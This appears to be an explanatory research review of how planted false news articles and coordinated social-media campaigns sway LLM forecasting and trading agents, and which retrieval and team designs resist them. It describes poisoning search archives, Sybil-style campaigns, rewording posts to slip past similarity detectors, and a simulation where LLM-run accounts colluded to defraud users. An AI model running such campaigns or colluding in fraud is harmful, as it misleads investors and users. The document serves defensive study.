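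## Do false articles mislead AI forecasters that search the news for themselves?

False articles often mislead AI forecasters, but only when the forecaster's search finds them. In most of the trading experiments, researchers gave the false text directly to the agent. A forecasting system that does its own searching may fill the model's context with genuine news instead and leave the false article out.

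### The article has to be found first

Suppose someone publishes a false report that Corvane, the invented pump maker, has lost its largest customer. A forecasting system then has to predict whether Corvane's shares will rise over the next five days. The false report has no effect if the system's search doesn't return it, and the model may discount it even if the search does. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) also distinguishes between finding a manipulated page and using it in an answer.

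Let r be the chance that the search returns the false article, and f the chance that the forecast reverses once the model has read it. A forecast can also reverse without the article, because models vary from run to run. Let n be the chance of that. Then

chance of a reversed forecast = r × f + (1 − r) × n.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, measured all three. They tested five designs that search once before forecasting. For the design that found the false article most often, r was 15%, f was 76% and n was 20%, for a total of about 28%. But 17 of those 28 points come from runs in which the model never saw the article.

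### What one article does once a model reads it

Zhang and Stadie used 183 questions about stocks, such as a company's return over the next five days. They also used 308 yes-or-no questions about sports, politics and economic releases, taken from prediction markets (where people bet on events) and similar sites. The five forecasting models were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.20, GLM-5.3 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. For each question, the researchers chose a direction for the forecast in advance and had another model write a news article about an invented event that supported it. The articles contained no instructions to the forecaster.

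One article reported that a regulator had fined Disney $2.5 billion. A forecasting system built on Grok had predicted that Disney's shares would rise 1.4% over five days. After its search found the article, the system predicted a fall of 2.4%.

To measure f, the researchers placed the false article first among the five passages the model read. They then counted how many of the forecasts that had contradicted the article switched to agree with it. The share was 82% on stock questions and 74% on prediction-market questions. Individual models ranged from 73% to 97%. Sports forecasts switched least often, at 51%, and political forecasts most often, at 88%.

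Chance explains only a small part of the false article's effect. Without the article, 17% of stock forecasts reversed on a second run, and prediction-market forecasts reversed 5% of the time when the search hadn't returned it. A genuine article in the same position changed 22% of stock decisions and 17% of prediction-market decisions, compared with 64% and 52% for the false article.

Zhang and Stadie conclude that the invented claim matters much more than the presence of a new document. Their control supports that, but it doesn't show that models trust false news more than true news. The false articles described dramatic events chosen to bear on the question, and the researchers kept a stock article only if it moved a separate model's forecast in the intended direction. They didn't select the genuine articles this way. A $2.5 billion fine would also be a good reason to lower a forecast for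 Disney if it were real.

The models couldn't reliably tell the false articles from genuine ones. When four of them judged each passage separately, they called 98% of the false passages fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine ones. They picked out the false passage 94% of the time when told that exactly one of the five was false, but a real forecaster wouldn't have that hint.

The forecaster's written explanation usually shows which article it relied on. In its explanations for the single-search forecasts, the forecaster gave the invented event as a reason 95% of the time and questioned whether the event was real only 6% of the time. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a much smaller model. The researchers added one misleading article to the material for each of 489 questions. The model adopted the article's claim and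 cited it on 81% of the questions, and mentioned but resisted it on 15%. It adopted the claim without mentioning the article on only 12 questions. A reader of the explanation therefore has a good chance of knowing what to check.

Smaller falsehoods had less effect. Zhang and Stadie found that changing one fact in a genuine article reversed 32% of one forecaster's opposing forecasts, while a wholly invented article reversed 74%. This fits the Bitcoin study by Liu and colleagues, where slightly altered news changed relatively few trades. Invented articles also had less effect on forecasts that looked further ahead. On a separate set of stock questions, they reversed 72% of seven-day forecasts and 54% of thirty-day forecasts.

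### Why wider searches find more false articles

Four of the five single-search designs found the false article in 2% to 4% of runs. The fifth, which combined keyword matching with a search for similar meanings, found it in 15% of runs, though its rate varied from 7% to 29% depending on the other news in the archive. For questions about whether a price would pass a certain level, the search returned the false article 5% of the time, because the archive's many real price reports crowded it out.

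Publishing the same story many times helped the attacker only a little. Eight versions of an article raised the chance that a forecaster would find at least one from 21% to 28%. Four articles that covered the invented event from different angles raised it from 25% to 59%, because different searches tend to return different angles.

Advanced forecasting systems run many differently worded searches themselves, so they can find a single false article in much the same way. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two such systems from their developers' published descriptions. One, the AIA Forecaster from the investment firm Bridgewater, uses ten agents that each run up to six searches, and a supervisor that can replace their average forecast with its own. The other, from xAI, the developer of Grok, averages eight forecasts. Both rank near the top of ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting systems.

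The table shows what happened when the researchers added the false article to the archive and let each system search as usual. The last four columns give the share of opposing forecasts that reversed.

| System | Search found the article | Stocks | Sports | Politics | Economic releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 17–33% | 33% | 16% | 31% | 30% |
| AIA Forecaster | 88–98% | 33% | 22% | 63% | 46% |
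| Grok system | 83–97% | 41% | 26% | 74% | 57% |

On stocks, the AIA Forecaster and the single search both had a 33% reversal rate, but for different reasons. The single search rarely found the false article, so most of its reversals happened by chance. The AIA Forecaster averages several forecasts, which reduces chance reversals. An ensemble of eight runs had a reversal rate of only 9% without an article, so the article probably caused most of the AIA Forecaster's reversals.

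The retrieval rates of around 90% include every run in which the article was found by at least one of the ten agents, or in at least one of the eight forecasts. The other agents may never have read it, and the other forecasts may have been made without it. When the researchers instead gave the article to every part of the Grok system, it reversed 93% of opposing stock forecasts, compared with 41% in the table.

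The choice of model also matters more than the table shows. The AIA Forecaster's results come from Gemini, GPT-5.6 and GLM, while the Grok system ran on Grok 4.20. When the researchers supplied the article directly and used Grok 4.20 in both systems, the reversal rates on stocks were 96% and 93%, compared with 54% and 60% with the other three models.

In 29% of runs in which the researchers supplied the false article, the explanation written by the AIA Forecaster's supervisor included a warning that the event was weakly sourced, for example that only one report mentioned it. But the supervisor's forecast replaces the average forecast only when its confidence is high. It replaced the average in 15 of 180 runs with normal searching, and in 11 of those it moved the forecast towards the false article.

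Both rebuilt systems searched an archive of roughly 3,000 to 4,500 short passages instead of the open web. On the web, a false article on an unknown website would compete with far more pages, and a search engine might rank it too low for any agent to see. Zhang and Stadie didn't test this because they would have had to publish false financial news. Stadie also co-wrote the technical report on the AIA Forecaster, so the rebuilt version probably follows the original design closely, apart from the missing web search.

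### Two false articles that contradict each other

An attacker might want to make a forecast too uncertain to use rather than push it in one direction. Zhang and Stadie tried this on 41 stock questions by giving the single-search forecasters two false articles, one implying a rise and the other a fall. A cautious forecaster might have predicted little change.

Two contradictory false articles reduced the share of forecasts that were too small for a user to act on from 68% to 31%, about the same as with one false article. However, the attacker lost control of the forecasts' direction, which followed the first article 86% of the time when it appeared alone and 44% of the time when the second contradicted it.

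The explanations mentioned the contradiction in 83% of cases, but none of the 614 expressed doubt about the direction. In one Texas Instruments example, the forecast was a 4.0% rise with the good news first and a 6.5% fall with the bad news first. Order usually mattered much less, and appearing first gave an advantage of about nine percentage points.

Part of this confidence may come from the instructions, which required a single figure for the return. The model therefore couldn't give a wide range, which would be a sensible response to a huge contract and a huge lawsuit on the same day. Even so, it rarely predicted no change and never expressed doubt in its explanation, though the instructions allowed both.

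### Small models and 17.4 million articles

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) used weaker models but a much larger archive of 17.4 million news articles from about 10,600 publishers. They tested the models on 500 ForecastBench questions with known answers. The models could use only articles that a web crawler had collected in the 60 days before the forecast date, so they couldn't look up the outcome.

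Each forecaster selected 20 articles, rated their relevance, summarised the best ones, made five forecasts and reported the median. Two forecasters used Qwen2.5-7B and the third used Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. Both are open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, far less capable than the ones Zhang and Stadie tested.

A forecast "flipped" if it crossed 50% in the attacker's direction. One false article pointing to "yes" flipped 56% of the standard Qwen forecaster's forecasts that had been below 50%. Three articles flipped 70%, five flipped 74% and ten flipped 89%. Five false articles arguing against the forecaster's original prediction flipped 69% of the standard Qwen forecaster's forecasts and 73% of those from a more cautious version.

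These figures overstate the effect of the false claims, because some forecasts would have flipped anyway. When the standard forecaster was run twice on clean data, 12% of its forecasts flipped. Adding five supposedly neutral articles flipped 30% from "no" to "yes", apparently because small models treat any coverage of an event as a sign that it will happen. Subtracting this 30% from the 74% leaves 44 percentage points attributable to the false content. The researchers had no matching control with one neutral article, so the net effect of a single false article is less certain.

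The neutral articles may have been a poor control. One about Tether, a company that issues a digital currency tied to the dollar, mentioned subpoenas from two regulators and a past shortfall of nearly $1 billion in reserves, so it was not neutral on whether Tether will become insolvent. If many of the neutral articles were like this, subtracting their effect removes too much, and 44 points is an underestimate.

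Despite the size of the archive, the search found the false articles 84% of the time, much more often than the single searches that Zhang and Stadie tested. One likely reason is that each forecaster selected 20 articles instead of five passages. Lu and Zhang also added the articles directly to the archive, so they didn't test whether a crawler would have collected them.

### Why a stricter filter made the forecaster easier to mislead

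The cautious Qwen forecaster kept up to five articles rated at least 5 out of 6 for relevance, while the standard one kept up to ten rated at least 4. The stricter filter improved forecasts on clean data but made the false articles more effective. Five false articles moved the standard forecaster's probability towards "yes" by 0.18 more than neutral articles did, and the cautious forecaster's by 0.22 more.

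A relevance filter checks whether an article is about the question, not whether the article is true. The attacker wrote the false articles for the question, so they averaged a relevance rating of 5.8, compared with 3.4 for genuine articles. Raising the required rating therefore removed mostly genuine articles.

| Forecaster | Articles kept | False articles among them | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
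| Standard | 10 | 4.1 | 41% |
| Cautious | 5 | 3.7 | 74% |

The cautious forecaster also had instructions to consider how often such events usually happen and to be sceptical of single-source reports. These instructions didn't prevent the larger shift, perhaps because five agreeing articles don't look like a single source. The experiment can't separate the effects of the instructions and the filter because both changed together, but the higher poisoning rate is a plausible explanation for the larger shift.

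### How much worse the forecasts become

Counting flips doesn't show how wrong a forecast is. A forecast that moves from 49% to 51% counts the same as one that moves from 15% to 95%. The Brier score measures the size of the error. If p is the forecast probability and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

Brier score = (p − y)².

A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and an answer of 50% always scores 0.25. Researchers report the average score across a set of questions.

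When Lu and Zhang asked whether Tether would become insolvent in 2025, the standard forecaster gave a probability of 0.15 without false articles and 0.95 with five of them. Tether did not become insolvent that year.

| | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Without false articles | 0.15 | (0.15 − 0)² ≈ 0.02 |
| With five false articles | 0.95 | (0.95 − 0)² ≈ 0.90 |

Tether was one of the most extreme cases. At least one of the false articles said the company had already filed for bankruptcy, which nearly answers the question. Across all 500 questions, five articles arguing against the original forecast raised the cautious forecaster's average score from 0.18 to 0.37.

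That forecaster was weak even with clean news. Only 15% of the events happened, so answering 15% every time would have scored about 0.13, better than any of the three forecasters scored with clean news. The study is therefore better evidence of how false articles affect weak forecasters than of how much they would harm a good one.

An average score can also hide an attack. When the false articles all pointed to "no", the standard forecaster's score improved from 0.250 to 0.217, because "no" was usually the right answer. Zhang and Stadie found a similar effect when they measured how often the forecaster got the direction right on their stock questions.

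| Stock questions | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| False article pointed the wrong way (87) | 50% | 15% |
| False article pointed the right way (96) | 46% | 86% |
| All (183) | 48% | 52% |

The attacker didn't know whether the shares would rise or fall and guessed correctly about half the time. The forecaster followed those guesses, so its accuracy rose sharply on some forecasts and fell sharply on others, and the average barely changed. A user who checked only average accuracy would see nothing wrong, although the attacker now largely determined the forecasts.

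The attack's effects on accuracy could cancel out on average because the forecaster was no better than a coin toss beforehand. If it had been right 70% of the time, following an attacker who was right half the time would have noticeably lowered its accuracy. Average accuracy is therefore least informative about an attack's effect when the questions are very hard to predict, as with short-term share prices.

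### Does it matter who published the article?

Lu and Zhang tested whether a respected publisher's name made a false article more effective. They labelled the same articles as coming from major news agencies, obscure websites or the most common publishers in the archive. The forecasts moved towards "yes" by 0.215, 0.212 and 0.214 respectively, so the label made practically no difference.

This seems to conflict with Wang and Saxena's trading experiment, in which a false report of an executive's arrest stopped working once they removed its reference to a source. They suggest that a trading agent gives weight to signs of credibility that a forecaster ignores. But other differences between the experiments could explain the results at least as well.

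The forecasting model may never have seen the publisher's name. It read summaries instead of the original articles, and the summarising instructions that Lu and Zhang print have a field for the article but no separate field for its publisher. If the summaries left out the publisher's name, the result comes from a fault in the forecaster's design and isn't evidence of how the model judges sources. The near-identical shifts fit this explanation, since even a weak preference for news agencies would probably have produced a larger gap.

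The teams also changed different things. Lu and Zhang changed the name of the outlet but left the text alone, including quotes from officials and analysts. Wang and Saxena removed the source mentioned within the report, such as federal investigators. A forecaster might respond to a quoted official as the trading agent did, but the labelling test couldn't show this because every version kept the quotes.

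There is good evidence that similar models respond to the source of a claim when it is shown. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, companies and other subjects. One of the models was Qwen2.5 7B, which two of the forecasters use. All 13 preferred a fact with a named source to one without, and 11 preferred both governments and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that vision-language models associate particular news outlets with different levels of credibility.

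However, Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could outweigh these preferences. Lu and Zhang used five agreeing articles in their labelling test, so repetition could have hidden an effect that would have appeared with a single article.

A missing label and the unchanged quotes seem more likely explanations than a basic difference between forecasting and trading. The trading result also rests on only one report about one stock. Zhang and Stadie showed their models a source name with each passage but never varied it, so their results can't settle the question. A better test would show the publisher's name directly to the forecasting model, use one false article at a time, and separately vary the outlet and the sources quoted in the text. Giving the same articles to a trading agent would then show whether the two tasks differ.

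## What does a coordinated social media campaign add to a single false post?

A coordinated campaign makes an agent more likely to read a false claim and makes the claim look better supported than it is. But volume alone may have little effect. In an experiment on Apple stock, planted posts with a random mix of good and bad news did not clearly harm a trading system, while uniformly negative posts lowered its return by several percentage points in a month.

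Coordination means several posts or accounts follow one plan while appearing unconnected. One person may run all the accounts, or several people may agree on what to post. People who simply share an opinion aren't coordinating, even if their posts look alike.

### Three effects on a machine reader

The most basic effect is that the agent reads more false posts. Suppose people publish 70 genuine posts in a day about Corvane, the invented pump maker, and an agent reads ten posts at random. If an attacker adds one false post, the agent has a 14% chance of reading it. If the attacker adds 30, the agent has a 98% chance of reading at least one, and on average three of its ten posts will be false. Real feeds don't select posts at random, and many favour those with likes and replies, which the attacker's accounts can supply.

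A campaign also shifts sentiment counts. Some trading systems give each post a score from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive) and use the average. If the 70 genuine posts average +0.2 and the 30 planted posts score −0.8 each, the average is

(70 × 0.2 + 30 × (−0.8)) ÷ 100 = (14 − 24) ÷ 100 = −0.1.

Sentiment toward Corvane has apparently turned from slightly positive to slightly negative. A single planted post would have lowered the average sentiment score only from 0.20 to 0.19. With these scores, the average turns negative once planted posts make up more than 20% of the total, and none of those posts needs to contain a checkable claim.

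Finally, separate accounts can look like independent confirmation. Say a claim about Corvane is as likely to be true as false, and each source is right 65% of the time. If k independent sources all support the claim, the odds that it is true are

(0.65 ÷ 0.35)ᵏ to 1.

One source makes the claim 65% likely, three independent sources make it 86% likely, and thirty make it practically certain. But if one person wrote all thirty posts, they provide no more evidence than one post. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this trick, usually called a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many.

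Sources can also be partly independent, for example when several people comment on the same rumour. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for reports whose errors follow a normal distribution. If ρ is the correlation between the errors, k reports are worth

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, thirty reports are worth fewer than two.

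### Do models treat copies as confirmation?

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested this with 80 false claims about invented people, so the models had no prior knowledge to rely on. Each model read one or more short news reports and judged whether the claim was true. The table shows how often the models accepted the false claims.

| What the model read | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
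|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three identical reports from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three differently worded reports from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

The two small models, Llama and phi4, were far more likely to accept a claim when identical text appeared under three names instead of one. But with ten copies, Llama's acceptance rate fell to 44% and phi4's to 50%. Identical copies had less effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it accepted every false claim when the wording varied, and an attacker with an LLM can vary the wording at almost no cost. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a related finding by another researcher, Naphade, that paraphrased repetition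 can persuade models more than distinct supporting documents do.

Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the claims after one report, so a campaign could add very little. The same may be true of trading agents that act on one alarming headline. Wang and Saxena's agent changed its decision more often after a single false factual claim than after one text that described several sources as agreeing. Coordination should matter more against an agent that waits for corroboration, but nobody has tested this with separate accounts.

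Newer models can weigh related reports well if someone tells them how the reports are related. Shao and colleagues gave three reports from each of two sources to four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They told the models how reliable the reports were and how strongly each source's reports depended on one another, then compared the models' probabilities with the exact answer. In some tests, they also told the models to count only the earliest report from each source.

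That instruction is correct when the other reports are pure copies, but it discards evidence when they aren't. When a source's reports erred independently, the instruction increased the average squared error of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol by 0.044. This is almost exactly the error that comes from following it exactly, so both models must have been nearly right without it. The instruction also hurt the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 when the reports were independent, but helped it when they were copies. An agent reading a real feed has a harder task, because nobody tells it which accounts belong together.

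### From stock-promoting bots to accounts run by AI

Coordinated stock promotion is much older than LLMs. In a pump-and-dump scheme, people buy a stock, promote it until other buyers raise the price, and then sell. In a "short and distort" scheme, they bet that the price will fall and spread bad news. Both work best on stocks that few people trade, because a small number of orders can move the price.

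Promoters may also create official records to make their accounts look respectable. The SEC's inspector general, in *Hong Kong Businessman Indicted*, describes charges that a man helped file false investment adviser forms for at least ten shell businesses. The conspirators allegedly used at least two of these sham advisers to attract small investors through social media. An agent that looked up one of these advisers in the SEC's records could have found a match.

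Automated accounts, or bots, made promotion easier. In *Cashtag piggybacking*, Cresci, Lillo and colleagues (2018) found groups of bots on Twitter that apparently promoted low-value stocks by mentioning them alongside popular ones. The bots used cashtags, which are ticker symbols preceded by a dollar sign, such as $AAPL for Apple. Anyone who searched for the popular stock would then also see the low-value one, and a program that collects posts by cashtag would collect mentions of both. Twitter suspended 37% of the suspicious accounts within months. Cresci and colleagues urged anyone who uses social media posts to predict the stock market to filter out bots first.

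An LLM can write every post differently and reply to other users, although some AI-run accounts still behave like older bots. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) examined 27,270 accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. About 14% showed at least one sign of coordination, such as identical posts or activity at the same times. In the largest operation, 136 accounts made 2,411 posts with the same command to create a digital token. These posts attracted little interest, with an average score of 1.3. Such signs don't prove that one person ran the accounts, since agents built on the same software may behave alike.

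In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI-run accounts do more harm when they work together. On a simulated social network, ten malicious accounts tried to persuade 100 ordinary users to send them money. LLMs ran both groups. The malicious accounts began with posts based on 28 kinds of fraud, including fake investments, and could then post, comment, like and send private messages.

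The malicious accounts controlled by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 defrauded 41% of the users when they could plan together in private and 17% when they couldn't. No other model's accounts defrauded more than 17%, and those controlled by most of the Llama and Qwen models defrauded 2% to 4%.

Accounts run by Qwen-2.5-72B defrauded only 2% of users, although they wrote more posts than accounts run by DeepSeek-R1 (534 against 396). The DeepSeek-R1 accounts wrote far more comments (1,548 against 113), which kept their posts near the top of other users' feeds. At least one accomplice joined the discussion on about 15% of the DeepSeek-R1 accounts' posts.

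Small differences in these results mean little. Ren, Zheng and colleagues report rates of 11%, 12% and 15% for DeepSeek-V3, another of the models, in different tests with the same numbers of accounts. Adding warning labels to fraudulent posts lowered the model's rate from 15% to 10%, only one percentage point more than the difference between the highest and lowest of those results.

Trading agents might also be less exposed than these simulated users, because an agent that only reads posts has no private conversations. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 11% of private conversations that lasted five rounds and 60% of those that lasted forty. Success also depended on which model ran the users. DeepSeek-V3 defrauded 11% of users run by Qwen-2.5-32B but only 1% of those run by DeepSeek-V3 itself.

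### Seventeen articles about soda ash

A case from China gives some idea of how much work a small campaign takes and how many people it reaches. On 3 August 2026 the Sichuan office of China's securities regulator announced a penalty against a trader who had used AI to turn online rumours into 17 false articles about a company that makes soda ash, a chemical used to make glass. *China Securities Journal*'s *用AI编造“小作文”，监管出手重罚* (2026) gives the times of the articles and their number of reads by the following day.

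| Published in 2023 | False claim | Articles | Total reads | Reads of the top article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 November, 16:05 to 18:07 | A broken boiler had stopped production for at least six months | 4 | 2,061 | 1,749 |
| 30 November, 20:06 to 20:48 | An earthquake had damaged the factory | 13 | 6,733 | 2,219 |

The trader published the second batch at about one article every three minutes. Yet all 17 articles together had fewer than 9,000 reads, and a single article accounted for 85% of the reads in the first batch. The extra versions seem to have helped mainly by giving the trader more chances for one of them to spread.

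The trader made 85,000 yuan (about $12,000) from soda ash futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date. The regulator confiscated the profit and fined him 400,000 yuan. He argued that the articles hadn't affected the market and that his profit didn't come from them. The regulator replied that any profit from trading while spreading false information counts as illegal. The 85,000 yuan therefore doesn't measure how far the articles moved the price, if at all.

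The case also provides no evidence about AI readers. Investors questioned the company and complained to the regulator, but neither the penalty decision nor the press coverage mentions a trading agent. An agent that looked for a denial could have found one fairly soon, since the company reportedly told investors on 1 December that the earthquake had not affected production (An Zhuo, 2026, *四川一男子2年前用AI编造“小作文”被追查*).

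All 17 articles came from one account, so a reader could easily see that they weren't independent. This was harder to see in an earlier case from Beijing. According to the financial site JRJ's *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚* (2026), one blogger published a false story about large chip orders, and another rewrote and exaggerated it, then published it separately. An agent could mistake the two versions for independent sources. The bloggers made less than 200 yuan each, and the regulator fined them 200,000 and 250,000 yuan.

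### A month of planted posts about Apple

Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, measured how a campaign affects a trading system. Their system used GPT-4o-mini in several roles. Three analysts read social media, news and company fundamentals (such as earnings), and a coordinator combined their reports into a view of the stock. A risk controller checked the order before it went through. The system traded Apple stock using historical data from 1 November to 1 December 2021.

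An LLM wrote the planted posts. In one version of the attack, each post was randomly positive or negative, and in the other, all were strongly negative. The researchers adjusted the number of planted posts until they made up 15%, 30%, 45%, 60% or 75% of those the social media analyst read. They therefore tested the effect of posts that reach the system, but did not test how hard it is to get them there.

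To measure risk as well as return, they used the Sharpe ratio, which compares an investment's average return with how much its returns fluctuate:

Sharpe ratio = √252 × average daily return ÷ standard deviation of daily returns.

A year has about 252 trading days, so the factor √252 converts the daily figure to an annual one. A higher ratio means more return for the same fluctuation. The table shows the change compared with the same system without planted posts, averaged over five runs.

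| Planted share of posts read | Random posts: return | Random posts: Sharpe ratio | Negative posts: return | Negative posts: Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | +2.0 points | +0.4 | −0.6 points | +0.9 |
| 30% | +0.9 | +1.1 | −3.2 | −5.5 |
| 45% | +2.3 | +2.0 | −3.6 | −6.0 |
| 60% | +1.6 | +1.0 | −4.3 | −6.2 |
| 75% | +1.7 | +0.6 | −4.4 | −6.1 |

Random posts did not hurt returns, presumably because the good and bad news largely cancelled out. Negative posts did little damage at a 15% share, but the Sharpe ratio fell sharply at 30% and hardly changed after that. The social media analyst's forecasts kept getting more pessimistic as the share rose. The coordinator's forecasts moved about half as far, because it also received input from the other two analysts.

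One month is too short to measure a Sharpe ratio reliably. If an investment returns 0.1% a day on average, with a standard deviation of 1%, its annualized ratio is 1.6. Over 21 trading days, lowering one day's return by two percentage points would reduce that ratio to nearly zero. The ratio's standard error over those 21 days is roughly √(252 ÷ 21), or 3.5.

Sua and colleagues acknowledge this problem and rely on the change between runs rather than the ratio, which removes some noise because both runs use the same prices. They also check the result against the return, which fell by 3 to 4 points once negative posts made up at least 30% of what the analyst read. But the size of the loss still depends on the month. Apple's shares rose by about 10% in this period, so a system that became pessimistic missed a gain. In a falling market, the same posts might have saved it money. The researchers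 didn't test a campaign of uniformly positive posts.

### Which system designs resisted the campaign

Sua and colleagues repeated the negative campaign with four other designs. The simplest was a single agent that read everything and made the decision. A "wide" design had two coordinators that exchanged views before the system combined their conclusions.

The other two designs were meant as defences. In the bull-bear design, one coordinator looked only for reasons to buy, another looked only for reasons to sell, and a third weighed their reports. In the triangulation design, three coordinators each compared a different pair of sources, such as news and social media. A fourth combined their views, giving more weight to those that agreed.

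| Design | Return, 30% planted | Return, 75% planted | Sharpe ratio, 30% planted | Sharpe ratio, 75% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −5.6 points | −5.4 points | −7.2 | −8.7 |
| One coordinator | −3.2 | −4.4 | −5.5 | −6.1 |
| Two coordinators | −1.4 | −1.4 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Bull-bear | −0.6 | −1.3 | +2.5 | +0.3 |
| Triangulation | −0.6 | −0.8 | +1.6 | +1.7 |

The single agent lost the most, and the two defensive designs lost very little. With Qwen2.5-7B in place of GPT-4o-mini, the single agent and the one-coordinator design again lost several points, while the defensive designs lost less than one. The positive Sharpe figures don't mean the attack helped. In another test, on TradingAgents, an existing system with its own bull and bear researchers, 15% negative posts lowered the return by 2.1 points but raised the Sharpe ratio by 7.8, because the system became more cautious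 and its returns fluctuated less.

Triangulation may work partly by limiting the influence of social media. The campaign barely affected one of its three coordinators, apparently the one that compared news with fundamentals and so never received the social media analyst's report. If an attacker also planted false news, that coordinator would lose its advantage.

The results also don't show whether the defences reduce earnings when there is no attack. Sua and colleagues report only the change from each design's own attack-free run, so a design that ignored most social media, true or false, would look robust. An owner choosing between designs would also need to know how much each one earned in that run. Other experiments with teams of agents have had mixed results.

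### How well detectors find campaigns

Software can look for accounts that behave alike, posts that resemble one another, or unusual trading. *AIMM* (Neela, 2025) combines all three into a daily risk score from 0 to 1 for each stock. The score reflects the number of posts, their sentiment, signs of bots and of coordination, and unusual prices or trading volume.

The evidence for AIMM is very limited. Neela tested it on 33 labelled days, each for one stock, and only three involved suspected manipulation. All three came from the 2021 surge in "meme stocks" such as GameStop, when many small investors bought shares that were popular online. Reddit data from that time was no longer available, so Neela generated artificial social media data to match published accounts of these events. The test therefore can't show whether AIMM would have found signs of coordination in the real posts.

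AIMM raised no alerts at its default threshold of 0.5, so it missed all three events. With the threshold lowered to 0.2, it caught all three without a false alarm. But because there were so few examples, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 29% to 100%, and its actual false-positive rate could be as high as 12%. At that rate, someone watching eight stocks would get about one false alarm every trading day.

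Some of the reported results also contradict each other. The paper describes GameStop alerts with scores above 0.55 as early as 22 days before the peak, but elsewhere gives GameStop's highest score that month as 0.45. Neela calls the results a proof of concept and says that setting a reliable threshold would take at least 100 labelled events.

AIMM measures coordination as the share of pairs of posts with very similar wording. If 30 of 100 posts are identical and the rest are all different, only 435 of the 4,950 pairs match, or about 9%. If an LLM rewords the 30 posts, the share could be close to zero. Metales and colleagues found that a standard detector of near-identical text caught 92% of lightly edited news articles but none of 600 articles reworded by three LLMs.

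They had more success by checking whether a later report mentions any new people, places or organisations. This check and a word comparison similar to AIMM's both distinguished the reworded articles from independent reports of the same event almost perfectly. A lower similarity threshold might therefore help AIMM, at the risk of more false alarms. Repetition is also normal in honest news. Metales and colleagues linked 19% of 200,000 genuine articles to a near-copy from another outlet, mostly because newspapers share agency reports or have the same owner.

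Monitoring accounts instead of text looks promising, but only in simulation so far. Ren, Zheng and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 review each account's public activity and remove the suspicious ones. It found about 75% of the malicious accounts without removing any ordinary users, and the share of users defrauded fell from 15% to 3%. On a real platform, genuine enthusiasts may also post constantly about one stock, and an outside trading agent may see only the posts, not the accounts' full history. Metales and colleagues leave the hardest case unsolved, in which separate sources report the same false claim in their own words without copying one another.

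## Does a team of AI agents catch a falsehood that a single agent believes?

A team of agents can reject a false report that would mislead a single agent, but some teams do no better than one agent. In a test by Wang and Saxena, false items changed 75% of a single agent's decisions. They changed 9% of a team's decisions when several analysts reported to one aggregator, and 74% when the analysts debated. A team's resistance seems to depend less on the number of agents than on whether it gives weight to evidence the attacker hasn't tampered with.

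### Four team designs

Many trading systems divide the work among several agents, each with its own instructions. Suppose one of these systems receives a false report that Corvane, the fictional pump maker, has lost its largest customer.

In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. For example, a news analyst summarises a false report of a loss, a risk evaluator comments on the summary, and a trader decides whether to trade. If the risk evaluator notes that nobody has confirmed the loss, the trader may wait. If the summary presents the loss as a fact, the later agents have little reason to doubt it.

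In an aggregator design, several analysts report separately to one agent, which combines their findings for the trader. One analyst may write that Corvane is in trouble, while another finds healthy sales in the company's filings and a third sees nothing unusual in the share price. The aggregator has to reconcile these reports and may describe the lost customer as a rumour.

In a debate, the analysts read one another's assessments and respond. The others may persuade the misled analyst to change its view, or they may adopt that view themselves. The trader then reads the whole discussion.

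In a vote, each of three analysts chooses "buy", "sell" or "hold", and two matching votes decide the outcome without any agent weighing the arguments. If one analyst is misled into voting "sell", the other two can outvote it by both choosing "hold", but the team sells if either of them also votes "sell" for an unrelated reason.

### One false item in three designs

Wang and Saxena compared three kinds of team (a chain, an aggregator design and a debate) with their single agent. They tested each on eight stocks, with one false item of each of their five kinds, and ran every combination five times. The table shows how often the agent or team changed its action.

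| What the agents read | Single agent | Chain | Aggregator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False factual claim | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| Vague claim about the mood | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| Hand-picked evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
| Invented indicators | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| Invented agreeing sources | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| **Average** | **75%** | **28%** | **9%** | **74%** |

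These figures compare each team with the single agent's clean baseline, so a team that rarely traded could look resistant even if it filtered out nothing. Wang and Saxena therefore rescored the same runs using each team's own clean decisions as the baseline. The rate rose slightly for the chain, to 31%, and for the aggregator, to 9.5%. It rose to 83.5% for the debate.

That check can't fully rule out passivity, because the aggregator team planned to trade only one of the eight stocks on clean data. An aggregator that ignored all news would have done just as well on the other seven. To find out, researchers would need to test whether the team trades when genuine news justifies it.

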